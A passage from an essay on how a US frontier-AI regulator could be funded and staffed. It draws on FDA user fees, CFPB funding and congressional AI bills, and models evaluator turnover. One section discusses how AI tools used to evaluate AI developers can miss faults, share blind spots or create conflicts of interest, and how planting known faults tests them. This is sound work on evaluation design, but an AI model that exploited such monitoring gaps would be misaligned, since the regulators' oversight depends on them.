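These remedies last only as long as their funding, and fees are one way to protect it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees to review their applications. Congress made the fees conditional on the agency's ordinary funding staying above a minimum, so that they would pay for additional staff instead of replacing taxpayers' money. The agency hired hundreds more reviewers, and approvals became much faster.

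The fees came with deadlines, however. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. If Carpenter's team was right, the deadlines prevented some of the more careful review that the extra reviewers should have made possible.

An AI agency with the British institute's budget, about $80 million a year, could charge five large developers $16 million each, which they could easily afford. But the agency would depend on five companies for its funding, and each would have more influence over its budget than any one reactor owner has over the NRC's.

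Congress can also guarantee an agency's funding by law, which spares it yearly budget negotiations but doesn't stop a later government from shrinking it. In 2010 Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a share of the central bank's funds instead of a yearly budget. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum share by nearly half, and the bureau's own leaders tried to dismiss most of its staff.

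Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December 2026, according to the news site Transformer, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Companies would have a strong reason to want the regulator well staffed, because every vacancy could delay a release, but they would also press its staff to hurry. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would probably have to rely more on their own judgement of what is dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, giving civil servants the kind of experience METR's staff are getting now. Most of its measures would start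 after 18 months. The NRC took an average of 137 days to fill a post in 2024, so a new regulator could hire and partly train people within those 18 months if it started at once, but it would struggle if it first had to design its own pay system.

### Using AI to store or replace expertise

AI tools can search an agency's old decisions, as the NRC's already do, and read far more transcripts than people can. The agency keeps these tools when staff leave, and a good one might let a new evaluator work like someone with several years' experience. They could also be the cheapest way to keep expertise.

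An evaluator that uses AI tools has difficulty knowing when they are wrong. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but METR was using Anthropic's models to help examine Anthropic. A government unit could repeat such an analysis with a competitor's model, or with an open model run on its own computers. Models from different companies may still share blind spots, because they are trained on much of the same text.

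Evaluators can also test the tool by hiding known faults in the transcripts. If m is the share of such faults that the tool misses, the chance that it catches all of 60 planted ones is

(1 − m)⁶⁰.

The chance of a perfect score on 60 planted faults falls to about 5 per cent when the miss rate, m, is 5 per cent, so such a score is good evidence that the tool misses fewer than one in twenty. But this applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, which would not have included the impurity in Fogbank. The unit would therefore need people to read a random sample of transcripts without the tool's help, partly to catch what it misses and partly to keep up their skill at reading them. Their hours would look wasteful in any year when they found nothing new, and so would be an easy target for cuts.

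### A staffing example

The table shows long-run figures for two versions of an imaginary agency with 50 evaluators. Each evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of leaving within a year in one version and a 30 per cent chance in the other. Within each version, newcomers and veterans are equally likely to leave, departures are spread evenly over the year, and the agency immediately replaces anyone who leaves with a person new to the work. Experience means time at the agency.

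If a is the yearly chance of leaving, the share of staff with more than n years' experience is (1 − a)ⁿ, and average tenure is −1 / ln(1 − a) years.

| | 10% turnover | 30% turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Average tenure | 9.5 years | 2.8 years |
| More than two years' experience | 81% (about 40 people) | 49% (about 25) |
| More than five years' experience | 59% (about 30) | 17% (about 8) |
| Less than one year's experience | 10% (5) | 30% (15) |
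| Recruits needed each year | about 5 | about 18 |

At 10 per cent turnover, the agency has eight people with more than two years' experience for every person in their first year. At 30 per cent it has fewer than two, and they have to train the new staff while doing most of the difficult work.

Average tenure is a poor warning sign in a young agency. If both versions started with 50 new people, average tenure after three years would be 2.6 years in one and 1.8 in the other, a difference of less than a year. The share of staff with more than two years' experience would differ much more, at 81 per cent and 49 per cent.

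Hiring also takes time. If each vacancy took 137 days to fill, as at the NRC, about two of the 50 posts would be empty at any time with 10 per cent turnover, and about six with 30 per cent.

The example also gives a rough idea of what better pay is worth. A raise of $50,000 for everyone would cost $2.5 million a year. If it cut turnover from 30 to 10 per cent, the agency would need about 13 fewer recruits a year and would save about $3 million, at $250,000 for each recruit's training year. The raise would then pay for itself, but cutting turnover by two-thirds is a lot to expect when the companies pay so much more.

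A mixed staff may be easier to achieve. If 20 of the 50 staff are permanent experts with 10 per cent annual turnover, and the other 30 are on short contracts or loan with 30 per cent turnover, average tenure is about 5.5 years and 62 per cent of the staff have more than two years' experience. About 17 people have more than five years' experience, twice as many as when all the staff turn over at 30 per cent. The agency still takes on about 13 newcomers a year who know the latest models.
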